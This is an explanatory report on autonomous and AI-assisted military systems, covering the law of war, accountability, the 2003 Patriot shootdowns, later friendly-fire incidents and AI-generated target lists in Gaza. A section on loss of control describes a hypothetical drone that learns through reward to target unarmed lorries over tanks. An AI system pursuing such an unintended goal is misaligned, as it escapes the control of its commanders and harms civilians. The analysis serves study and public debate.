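# Autonomous and human-machine military systems that break the norms of war: loss of control and accountability

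## What armed forces are expected to do, and what autonomy changes

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces use some such weapons, and many more hybrid systems, also called human-machine teams, in which people and machines share the work of finding, choosing and attacking targets. Suppose an army sends a drone to destroy armoured vehicles along a road, and enemy jamming cuts its radio link. The drone's software classifies a tractor pulling a trailer full of farm workers as an armoured vehicle. The drone attacks, killing civilians whom the law of war protects, and nobody can call it back. Nobody is held accountable at the inquiry, where the operator blames the commander who ordered the flight, the commander cites the test results, and the manufacturer says the army never asked for tests on farmland.

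Not everyone accepts that such weapons raise a new problem. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, treats military artificial intelligence (AI) as one more step in a long trend towards killing from a distance, and argues that responsibility stays with the people who authorise force. Some advocates go further and expect machines to behave better than soldiers, since software feels no fear, fatigue, anger or wish for revenge. Filler rejects that argument because a machine can follow rules consistently and still cause a wrong. But he also thinks that a commander who turns down a more precise AI-enabled option, and so accepts avoidable deaths, is not blameless. Judging between these views depends on what armed forces owe to civilians and enemies.

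### The law

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict, whichever side started it. Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. More than 170 states have joined it. The United States and Israel have not, but both accept its core rules on targeting as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

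Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. A gun crew may shell an ammunition dump, for example, but not the village school beside it. In cases of doubt, the Protocol requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a house, a school or a place of worship serves no military purpose. A building becomes a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A warehouse that is a lawful target while troops are using it can therefore become unlawful to attack once they leave.

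Proportionality applies when an attack on a lawful target will also harm civilians. The Protocol bans the attack if the expected harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", so a commander may not bring down an apartment block full of families to kill one sniper on the roof. The Protocol has no formula for "excessive". The commander has to weigh expected civilian harm against expected military advantage, though the two are quite different things, and others later judge the decision by what the commander could expect at the time.

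Precautions are the feasible steps that an attacker must take to verify targets and spare civilians, as when a pilot delays a strike on a bridge until a bus has crossed. The attacker must take them even if the enemy breaks the law, for example by hiding its guns among civilians.

The law also protects people who can no longer fight. Infantry who see an enemy drop his rifle and raise his hands, or see that his wounds have left him helpless, must stop shooting at him as long as he does not attempt a hostile act or try to escape. Nobody may order that there be no survivors. The rule on surrender covers anyone the attacker recognises as out of the fight and anyone who, in the circumstances, "should be recognized" as such. On a natural reading, an army cannot excuse itself by saying that its sensors do not detect raised hands.

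Article 36 of the Protocol also requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A ministry that buys a homing missile, for example, must find out whether crews can direct it at a specific military objective, because the Protocol counts attacks with weapons that cannot be aimed this way as indiscriminate. The review must take place before troops receive the weapon, according to *Legal Review of New Weapons*, a factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that works to spread and uphold this law. The state must not use a weapon that would break the law in every circumstance, and must restrict the use of one that would break it only in some.

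Compliance looks poor. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to carry out such reviews. The United States conducts them as a matter of policy but denies that customary law requires them, and Israel praises them without calling them an obligation. AI makes the reviews harder. A reviewer must understand the training process and test results well enough to give a legal opinion, but even the developers of a neural network cannot always explain why it acts as it does. In principle, a battlefield commander with a legal adviser can do the review, but Buchan doubts that they would have the technical knowledge to review AI-enabled weapons, or be able to reach anyone who does.

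A programmer could copy very little of these rules directly into software. Attackers must presume, anticipate, recognise and weigh in circumstances that change by the hour. A soldier firing a rifle makes the judgement seconds before the shot. With an autonomous weapon, people have to make it earlier, when they design the weapon, test it, choose the area and the hours in which it may operate, and switch it on. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether judgement so far in advance can satisfy the law.

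### What liberal democracies add

The law of war binds both dictatorships and democracies, but liberal democracies profess further commitments, the oldest of which is civilian control of the military. Elected officials decide whether to fight and for what, and officers obey. Shulkitas (2026) explains in *The Discipline of Refusal* that officers must therefore accept consequential decisions they believe to be wrong. An officer corps that refused every lawful order it disliked would be putting its own judgement above that of the elected government.

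Democracies also publish their rules. Anyone can read in the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* which orders a soldier must refuse. Democracies promise to investigate when their attacks kill civilians, and to learn from what they find. The United States adopted a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan for this purpose in 2022, and the Pentagon set up a steering committee and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence under the plan.

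The last commitment is the soldier's duty to refuse a plainly illegal order. International law also contains this duty, but it depends on a political setting in which a private can refuse a colonel's order and expect a fair hearing. Machines differ most from soldiers in this respect, as discussed below.

### "Civilised" armed forces

People often call these the standards of "civilised" nations, a word with a legal history. In 1868 a group of states signed a declaration in St Petersburg against certain explosive projectiles, on the ground that "the progress of civilization" should soften the calamities of war. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, the Russian diplomat and jurist Fyodor Martens used the word in what is now called the Martens Clause, one of the best-known sentences in the law of war.

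Martens wrote his clause to save a treaty. *The origins, causes and enduring significance of the Martens Clause*, an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, recounts how the delegates had agreed on every article of a convention on land warfare when Belgium, on behalf of the smaller states, demanded a right of armed resistance for people under occupation. The great powers refused, and the smaller states threatened to leave. Overnight, Martens drafted a passage for the preamble that left the articles unchanged. Where the treaty had no rule, the passage kept populations and belligerents under the protection of international law as it results from "the usages established between civilized nations", the laws of humanity and the requirements of the public conscience.

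The first article of Additional Protocol I repeats the clause with changes. Civilians and combatants are now protected by principles based on custom, humanity and "the dictates of public conscience". The Protocol drops the reference to civilised nations, an expression that *The origins, causes and enduring significance of the Martens Clause* calls clearly outdated. A Geneva Convention of 1949 in the ICRC treaty database still refers, in its article on withdrawal, to usages "established among civilized peoples". The clause has grown in standing. The ICRC casebook describes it as a customary rule of general application, and the preamble to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states now discuss autonomous weapons, repeats it almost word for word. The clause matters to that discussion because it applies to cases that no treaty covers, and no treaty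 deals with autonomous weapons by name.

Critics of the word "civilised" object that it was once used to decide whom the law protected. European lawyers of the nineteenth century reserved full membership of the legal community for states they considered civilised, and many of them held that colonial armies owed the peoples of Africa and Asia much less than they owed one another, or nothing at all. The criticism fits the texts, since Martens named his own textbook *The Contemporary International Law of Civilized Nations*. Wars against colonial domination, alien occupation and racist regimes did not count as international conflicts, which are governed by a fuller set of rules, until Additional Protocol I, according to the summary on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu's *Additional Protocol (I) to the Geneva Conventions, 1977* (1977).

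Another objection is that democracies break their own standards. Martens faced this objection in his first public lecture, in January 1871, when he had to admit that two of Europe's "most civilized nations", France and Prussia, were then trampling on the principles he was about to teach. A current example is the US campaign against boats that the government accuses of smuggling drugs. US forces have killed 223 people in at least 68 strikes since September 2025, according to Campbell (2026), *UN report says drug boat strikes are war crimes*. Ben Saul, the UN special rapporteur on counterterrorism and human rights, found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes were murders under international law and concluded that the campaign could amount to crimes against humanity. The Trump administration maintains that it is in an armed conflict with groups it has designated as terrorists and that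 the strikes are lawful.

The promise to investigate has also weakened. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth polled his top commanders about cutting the civilian-harm programme. All of them advised keeping it intact, but he gutted it, according to *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026). In May 2026 the department's inspector general published its *Evaluation of the DoW's Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (Department of War Office of Inspector General, 2026). Officials had in effect been shutting down parts of a programme that Congress requires, and may have been breaking federal law, according to a summary of the report by Stars and Stripes (2026). By August the Pentagon was considering restoring part of the programme. *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (CBS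 News, 2026) reported the Pentagon's count of civilians killed by its operations in 2025, which leaves out everyone who died on the boats.

None of these decisions required an autonomous weapon. Anyone comparing machines with armed forces therefore has to specify whether they mean armed forces as the manuals describe them or as they behave in the field. A machine that fell short of the manuals might still do better than some armies. But the UN expert, the inspector general and the commanders who objected could all point to a written standard and to officials who had departed from it. Critics fear losing that ability when software picks the target.

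### The duty to refuse

In 1968 American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, and a court martial later convicted one of their officers, Lieutenant William Calley. According to Shulkitas, the case made clear that a subordinate cannot use an order as a defense if a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known it was unlawful. American officers now learn to refuse orders to fire on noncombatants, to give no quarter, or to cause undue civilian suffering by cutting off food or water. An ICRC teaching text for soldiers says that under international law, anyone who carries out an illegal order commits a war crime if he knew, or could reasonably have been expected to know, of the circumstances that made it unlawful. The British, Belgian, Indian and South African military manuals impose a duty to disobey unlawful orders, while the French manual requires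 subordinates to voice their objections.

The duty to refuse covers only manifestly illegal orders, and some lawyers would confine that to genocide and crimes against humanity. A soldier may also know too little to judge whether an order is legal. One Air Force veteran told Campbell that a door gunner on a boat strike may "know barely anything about what's going on". Someone who refuses an order that the military considers lawful risks immediate punishment and the end of their career. Still, a deliberate strike involves many people. Wes Bryant, who controlled hundreds of air strikes and later led civilian-harm assessments at the Pentagon, told Campbell that the process can include intelligence staff, strike controllers, commanders and military lawyers, and that any of them can object.

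A machine has no such duty, and nobody can court-martial it for obeying an unlawful order. Engineers could program it to refuse some orders. In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard ask whether a future robot should decline an order that appears manifestly unlawful, and they think it may be able to. But a block of this kind is a rule written in advance, so it covers only the cases its author foresaw, and the people who give the illegal order may also have the authority to switch the block off.

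Automation also reduces the number of people who might object. If software does the work of analysts and controllers, fewer people know about a strike in advance, and a government fighting an unpopular or unlawful war faces less risk of refusal. How much this matters depends on how often soldiers refuse. Most of the worst crimes in war were committed by people who could have said no, and who later explained that they had orders. Human refusal is a real but unreliable safeguard, which is why some writers would rather have both the person and the block.

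### From decision support to autonomous weapons

Buchan divides military AI into systems that support decisions and systems that make them, and acknowledges that the division is crude. A decision-support system may propose or rank targets, sift drone footage, track a vehicle or predict the outcome of several plans, but a person makes the decision. A decision-making system acts on its own output once people have deployed it, and an autonomous weapon system is the best-known example.

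Between the extremes lies a range, which military writers describe by a person's place in "the loop", the repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting:

- With a person *in* the loop, the weapon does not fire until someone approves the particular attack.
- With a person *on* the loop, the weapon fires by itself while someone watches and can stop it. Batteries that shoot down incoming missiles can run this way, because a missile may leave the crew only seconds.
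- With people *out of* the loop, the weapon selects and attacks and nobody supervises the engagement. A landmine is a crude ancestor. Some loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area until their sensors find a match for a target, are a modern case.

These phrases describe how a weapon is used more than what type of hardware it is. A crew can switch the same battery from one mode to another in a single night, and a commander who has no say over the individual target may have carefully chosen the area, the hours and the class of target. Filler reports that the United States and several of its allies increasingly regard these earlier choices as the real means of control. Many critics answer that a weapon needs "meaningful human control". Definitions vary, but the standard requires people to understand, limit and be answerable for the weapon's use of force.

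A person's formal place in the loop is also a weak guide to what that person contributes, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An analyst who has watched a program give good answers all week, and who has twenty seconds for the next one, will probably approve it. The program only has to be fast and usually right for this to happen. Filler describes the same habit in commanders who treat an algorithm's output as a finding when it is only one input to their judgement. A forecast with a percentage attached can make one of several possible futures look settled, and it gives the commander something to blame. Filler argues that following an algorithm without questioning it is ethically no different from opening fire on an unverified report. People can resist this bias. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov disbelieved a satellite system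 that was reporting an American nuclear launch, and he was right. But a safeguard is not strong if it depends on someone doing the same on every shift.

Because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, a decision-support system can in practice work much like an autonomous weapon, even if a human approves every strike. Conversely, a commander has little to misjudge when using an autonomous weapon that attacks only submarines in an empty stretch of sea.

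### Three ways to go wrong, and what it means to lose control

When a military machine does something nobody wanted, the cause may be a malfunction. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a cycle of sensing, decision-making and intervention, any of which can fail. The sensors may distort the scene, the processing may become corrupted, or the action may come at the wrong moment.

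A machine may also follow bad instructions exactly, as when a missile flies to coordinates that someone typed in wrongly. In Filler's subtler example, developers train an algorithm in cities, where certain behaviour reliably marks a fighter, and an army then uses it in the countryside, where farmers behave the same way every day. The software works as specified and flags the farmers as fighters. Filler blames the person who trusted the software's certification without asking whether it applied in the countryside.

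The remaining possibility is that the machine pursues a goal nobody intended. This can happen with systems that learn, because developers train them by rewarding good results instead of writing out the goal. Suppose a simulator awards points for every vehicle that a drone sets on fire, and unarmed lorries burn more easily than tanks. Training may then produce a drone that targets lorries over tanks, although a technician would find no fault in it and nobody ordered it to target them. Chin and colleagues call the general problem goal misalignment, meaning that one part of a system works towards something that departs from the purpose of the whole.

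The cause matters because the remedies have little in common. Maintenance and backup parts help against malfunctions. Better intelligence and clearer orders help against bad instructions, a problem armies have always had. A system with an unintended goal may pass every test in which that goal and the right one lead to the same behaviour, so the error appears only in the field. After a real incident, investigators may be unable to tell the three causes apart, especially when the wreckage, data and software belong to a military that does not want to share them.

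Military writers use "loss of control" narrowly, to mean that a system acts outside what its commanders intended and authorised, and that they cannot correct it in time. A battery that locks on to an airliner but stops when the operator presses the button has malfunctioned, but its crew has kept control. A general who sends drones to massacre a village has committed a crime, but he has also kept control, because the drones did what he wanted. Chin and colleagues prefer a wider definition, under which control is the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On their account, people can lose control through quite simple machines, without any superintelligence and without the machine gaining control itself. They add that control always belongs to somebody at some level. A crew can lose control of one missile while the general keeps control of the battle, and a general can have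 perfect control of the weapons in a war that parliament no longer directs.

Accountability means that an identifiable person must explain what happened and bear the consequences, which may be dismissal or prison. Filler distinguishes it from traceability, the technical ability to reconstruct from logs how a system reached its output. Machines may well improve traceability, since they can record every option they discarded and a frightened young soldier cannot. But a log only supplies evidence, and a person must still answer for what happened. Additional Protocol I relies on this, since it requires armed forces to have a command that is responsible for its subordinates and a disciplinary system that enforces the law. Filler's model is a captain who is asleep in her cabin when her ship collides with another through negligence. The navy still relieves her of command, because she answers for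 the crew she built. But she could train, question and punish her crew, and philosophers who believe in a "responsibility gap" doubt that her case extends to a machine whose behaviour no commander could have foreseen.

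## The Patriot missile battery shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot, a US Army missile system that shoots down aircraft and incoming missiles, destroyed two aircraft from its own side, although crews operated and supervised it throughout. On 23 March a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado bomber over Kuwait, killing both crew members. A Patriot radar later locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an Iraqi one and fired a missile at it, hurting no one. On 2 April another Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing the pilot.

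Shooting down an allied aircraft by mistake does not normally break the law of war, but the same kind of mistake can bring down an airliner and kill civilians. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of the human role in air defence, discusses the Patriot cases alongside the shootdowns of three airliners: Iran Air flight 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines flight 17 in 2014 and a Ukrainian airliner in 2020.

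### Two modes

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station for the crew. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Army air defence, describes two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the computer tracks and classifies objects but launches a missile only if an operator approves. In automatic mode, it launches unless an operator stops it.

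Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard would have encountered little friendly traffic that it could mistake for a target, and commanders in a nuclear war would have tolerated a high risk of error. Patriot covers lower, busier airspace. Hawley's early studies suggested that its automatic mode could not handle ambiguous cases, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews in its guidance not to use that mode.

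That changed in the Gulf War of 1991. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to approve each step, so crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. Soldiers described near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot shot none down. Hawley thinks the Army came home with too much confidence in the system. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning of the dangers. In 2004 one of the Army's investigators told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq.

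### The Tornado

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF board of inquiry. At 2.48 am local time, the Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, the second of a pair. It had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet. The Patriot's radar measured its flight path, and the software found that the path met its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide rather than on the threat from Iraq.

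The crew, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent a coded identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but received no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire, which their rules allowed in self-defence. According to *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), the battery was in semi-automatic mode, which required an operator to approve the launch, and the operator approved it.

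The IFF safeguard had failed on both the aircraft and the battery. The Tornado's encrypted transponder passed a check before take-off, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Procedures existed for aircraft without IFF, but the crew did not know they needed them. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery.

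The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and had no wider picture of the air traffic around them. The board lists this as "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working on its own, not that the weapon fired without a person.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They had batteries keep the software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, which prevented firing. Pilots were already nervous about the Patriots. In his last e-mail home, Lieutenant Nathan White, an F/A-18 pilot, listed avoiding American Patriots among his top concerns, according to UPI (2003).

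On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars working close together could produce such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. The tactical director at the battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Hawley thinks the director either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure. The interceptor's own seeker switched on near the target's predicted position, found no ballistic missile there, and locked on to White's jet.

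Other accounts differ from Hawley's. In a summary quoted in a press report in the AI Incident Database, US Central Command, which ran the war, said that operators believed the missile was real and that the command centre ordered two launches. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, implies that the software classified the jet itself as a ballistic missile. In Hawley's account, the software never classified the jet at all. His version is the most detailed and explains how a missile meant for a fast target could hit a slow aircraft, but Scharre, who corresponded with him, still described that step as unexplained.

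The crew that shot down the Tornado fired deliberately, on bad information. If Hawley is right, the officer who set off the second launch did not intend to fire, which is much closer to what military writers call loss of control. The loss was not complete, since an operator can abort a Patriot missile in flight.

### What the inquiries blamed

The British board named eight factors that contributed to the Tornado's loss, including the classification criteria, the missing radio link, the IFF failures and the routing of aircraft without regard to where the Patriots were. It also criticised the Army's training, which had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had drilled them on generic threats instead of Iraqi ones or false alarms. If the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

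The Defense Science Board reviewed the whole campaign and found three shortfalls. IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the panel could not understand why nobody had fixed it. Air-defence systems did not share information, so a battery could be "very much alone". The batteries' largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, which Iraq did not mount. In 30 days they engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

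Hawley puts more weight on the Army as an organisation. It trained crews too briefly, relied on rote drills, and moved people to other jobs before they became expert. *Machine Failing* goes back further, to a software contract that the defence company Raytheon won in 1985. Raytheon and the Army left user testing until late in development, when changing the basic design was no longer practical. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or told trainees about it.

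Scharre calls the shootdowns "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are bound to happen eventually in complex systems whose parts react to one another quickly. That seems right for the ghost track but is less convincing for the Tornado, where most of the faults were known or easy to find. Scharre himself thinks better design and training could have prevented two of the three failures behind that shootdown.

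### Who answered for it, and what changed

Central Command found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had followed existing procedures and rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Caplin (2004), the British junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the board was judging, with hindsight, a man who had done what the Army trained him to do. Central Command's spokeswoman later said that "no disciplinary action was warranted".

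Some safety engineers would approve of blaming no one. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, reanalyses the Tornado case on the principle that "blame is the enemy of safety", because investigators who find an operator to blame tend to stop looking for other causes. That is a good rule for finding causes, but it does not help the dead airmen's families learn who should have fixed the IFF. A finding that everyone followed the rules also does not establish who is responsible for the rules.

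As a first remedy after the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire even in self-defence. Every launch now needed its specific permission, which often takes longer to get than a ballistic missile attack allows. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the war, and that luckily Iraq fired no more missiles for it to intercept. He reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

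The Army later added checks before a launch and taught crews to question the system's classifications. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended testing every aircraft's IFF after take-off and fitting a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. Scharre wrote in 2016 that the Army had corrected the problems behind the shootdowns. But a year later Hawley reported that training was not substantially longer, crews still moved on too soon, and tests of new software still produced incidents like those of 2003, especially when events did not follow the script. Hawley's account is more persuasive because he had spent decades working on the system.

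### What a supervisor can do in a minute

After the shootdowns, the general in charge of Army air defence training asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's answer is discouraging. People are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and slow to take over when it goes wrong. Simulators help less than one might hope, because the situations that most need a person are the hardest ones to simulate. An automated system with a poorly trained crew is, he concludes, in practice a fully automated one. (Experiments on automation bias, discussed below in connection with Gaza, point the same way.)

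The crew that shot down the Tornado had little time and almost nothing to check the symbol against. They received no IFF response, their link to headquarters was poor, and their screen showed only the software's conclusion. *Machine Failing* doubts that more experienced operators would have done much better with as little time and information. The British board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. These views are compatible, and together they suggest that better information would have helped more than faster reactions.

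Because real targets were rare, the system could be extremely reliable per aircraft and still be wrong in nearly one engagement out of five. The Defense Science Board estimated that batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they did so two million times, and the system made a fatal error only once in a million observations, it would still shoot down two friendly aircraft. With only nine real missiles to engage, two of the eleven engagements would be mistakes, or 18 per cent, which is the rate Scharre reports.

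Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disbelieved a missile warning in 1983, had this kind of advantage. Scharre explains that the system reported five American missiles, and Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five. He had no second sensor, but he knew what a real attack should look like. A Patriot crew could have learned that an apparent missile in that sky was quite likely to be a friendly aircraft. They might still have fired, because wrongly holding fire against an anti-radiation missile could get them killed within a minute.

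Supervision in the last minute therefore helps, but much less than the phrase "a human in control" suggests. Most of the decisions that could have saved the Tornado came earlier, when people wrote the classification criteria, planned the air routes, and deployed the battery without its radios.

### The case for automatic defence

Failing to fire also kills people. In February 1991 a Scud hit a US barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery had failed to intercept it because of a software timing error that grew the longer the computer ran without a restart. In 2003 Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and the missiles caused no coalition deaths or damage.

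Despite his criticism, Hawley supports highly automated air defence in some conditions. If many missiles arrive at once, operators who insist on approving each shot will be overwhelmed, so trusting the machine too little becomes dangerous. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* likewise argues that automation would have made more sense in 2003 if Iraq had launched heavy missile attacks.

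This is a strong argument, and a ban on automatic defence would probably lead to more deaths. The batteries involved in the F/A-18 shootdown were already set up to fire automatically only at ballistic missiles, which fly quite differently from aircraft. That restriction is the natural compromise, but it helps only if the track is real and the people giving orders know which mode the battery is in.

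### Air defence in 2025 and 2026

The Patriot has changed since 2003, including the screens its operators use. By 2018 its maker, Raytheon, was working on their first new look in decades, according to Defense News' *Raytheon’s new Patriot missile software is more first-person shooter, less ‘Pong’* (2018). Crews still have little time to act. When Iran attacked Al Udeid air base in Qatar in June 2025, Patriot crews there had about two minutes "to either succeed or fail", said General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who believed it was the largest single Patriot engagement in US history. By August 2026, Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Needs New Strategy, Improved Command For Air Defenses* (2026) was describing the largest air and missile defence fight the country had ever faced.

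The same faults have also appeared in other systems. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, under attack by Yemen's Houthi movement, fired at two American F/A-18s that its crew mistook for cruise missiles. It destroyed one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. The ship's IFF was failing and the watch team did not know, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The data link that should have shown friendly aircraft had also been unreliable for weeks. Someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", yet the strike group's watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

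This time the Navy held the captain responsible. Its investigators called his decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent", and the Navy relieved him of command. It will not publish what other punishments it imposed. The admiral in charge of the fleet admitted that he had failed to assess the accumulated risk. The Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting software in Aegis, the automated combat system on its warships.

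People also shoot down friendly aircraft when less automation is involved. In March 2026 three American F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) named a Patriot battery as the suspected cause and compared the case with the 2003 shootdowns, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that at least one Kuwaiti fighter jet was suspected. On 4 December 2026 an American aircraft shot down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, according to Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026). All the aircrew survived. Judging automatic defence fairly would require comparing its error rate with that of pilots and gunners in equally crowded skies, but a handful of accidents is too few to estimate either rate.

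Some manufacturers now want to remove the minute in which a human decides whether to fire. *Powerus unveils fully autonomous drone interceptors* (Terrill, 2026) describes the Guardian 3, an interceptor that launches as soon as a threat is detected and uses AI to strike it. A swarm of drones may leave no time for human review. But a crew that cannot review each launch depends entirely on whoever decided what counts as a threat, and the broad missile criteria of 2003 were one such decision. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) treats such defences as a fairly familiar problem. Its greater concern is that modern AI is moving into a wider range of operations than the older, bounded systems covered.

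## Machine-made target lists in Gaza

On 7 October 2023 armed groups led by Hamas attacked southern Israel, killing about 1,200 people and taking more than 250 hostages, by Israel's count. Israel responded by bombing Gaza far more heavily than ever before. In the first 35 days its army attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014, as Ben Daniel (2026) recounts in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*. Software helped intelligence officers find so many targets.

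The Israeli army largely chose how fast its officers checked the names on target lists, because those officers were usually in no immediate danger. The Patriot crews of 2003, by contrast, had about a minute to judge a symbol on a screen, and one crew believed a missile was coming straight at it.

Two well-known programs are Lavender, which rates people, and Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), which proposes buildings and other fixed targets. Both are decision-support systems, because a person has to approve the strike and other units carry it out.

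### How a name reached the list

Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site Local Call. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets. Some technical details come from Israeli officers' own publications, which Human Rights Watch (2024) analysed. In February 2023, the head of AI at Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, gave a presentation on a tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or a program built on the same technology.

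Israel collects phone locations, call records, video, payment data and information on family ties for nearly everyone in Gaza, according to the legal scholar Taylor Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak in an interview with a German news site, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). The program then applies positive-unlabelled learning. Analysts label a small group of people whom they believe to be militants. Everyone else is unlabelled, so the program has no confirmed civilians to learn from. It looks for what the suspected militants have in common and measures how closely each unlabelled person resembles them.

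Nobody outside the army knows which features put someone on a target list. Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200, described a similar "target machine" in a 2021 book. His examples of suspicious behaviour include sharing a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses, which families fleeing bombardment also do.

Each person receives a score from 1 to 100, and officers decide how high it must be for someone to become a target. One officer said that the number of targets kept changing because it depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative.

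Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", then alerted operators when a marked man entered his family home, and aircraft often bombed the house at night. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army has a tool with this tracking function but could not confirm how it works.

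Less is known about Gospel. Press reports say its targets include tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", civilian buildings that the army attacked to shock people and turn them against Hamas. If that description is right, attacks on power targets are unlawful however accurately the software classifies the buildings, because an army may not attack a civilian building for its effect on public opinion.

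### The figures of April 2024 and the army's reply

The army denied the story on the day it appeared, stating that it does not use AI to designate people as targets, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. The denial is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 presentation. The IDF (2024), as the Israeli army calls itself, gives a longer and more careful answer in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, which it last updated in October 2026. The two accounts differ on nearly every point that matters:

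| | Officers who spoke to Abraham | The army |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender does | It marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants | It is a database that cross-references existing intelligence, and not a list of people to attack |
| Who checks a name | One officer, often for about 20 seconds | An analyst examines the evidence, an intelligence officer approves the target, and a commander decides on the strike |
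| Errors | About 10 per cent of the names | The tools reduce errors (the army gives no rate) |
| Expected civilian deaths | Up to 15 or 20 allowed for a low-ranking target | Staff assess each strike individually, never by category |

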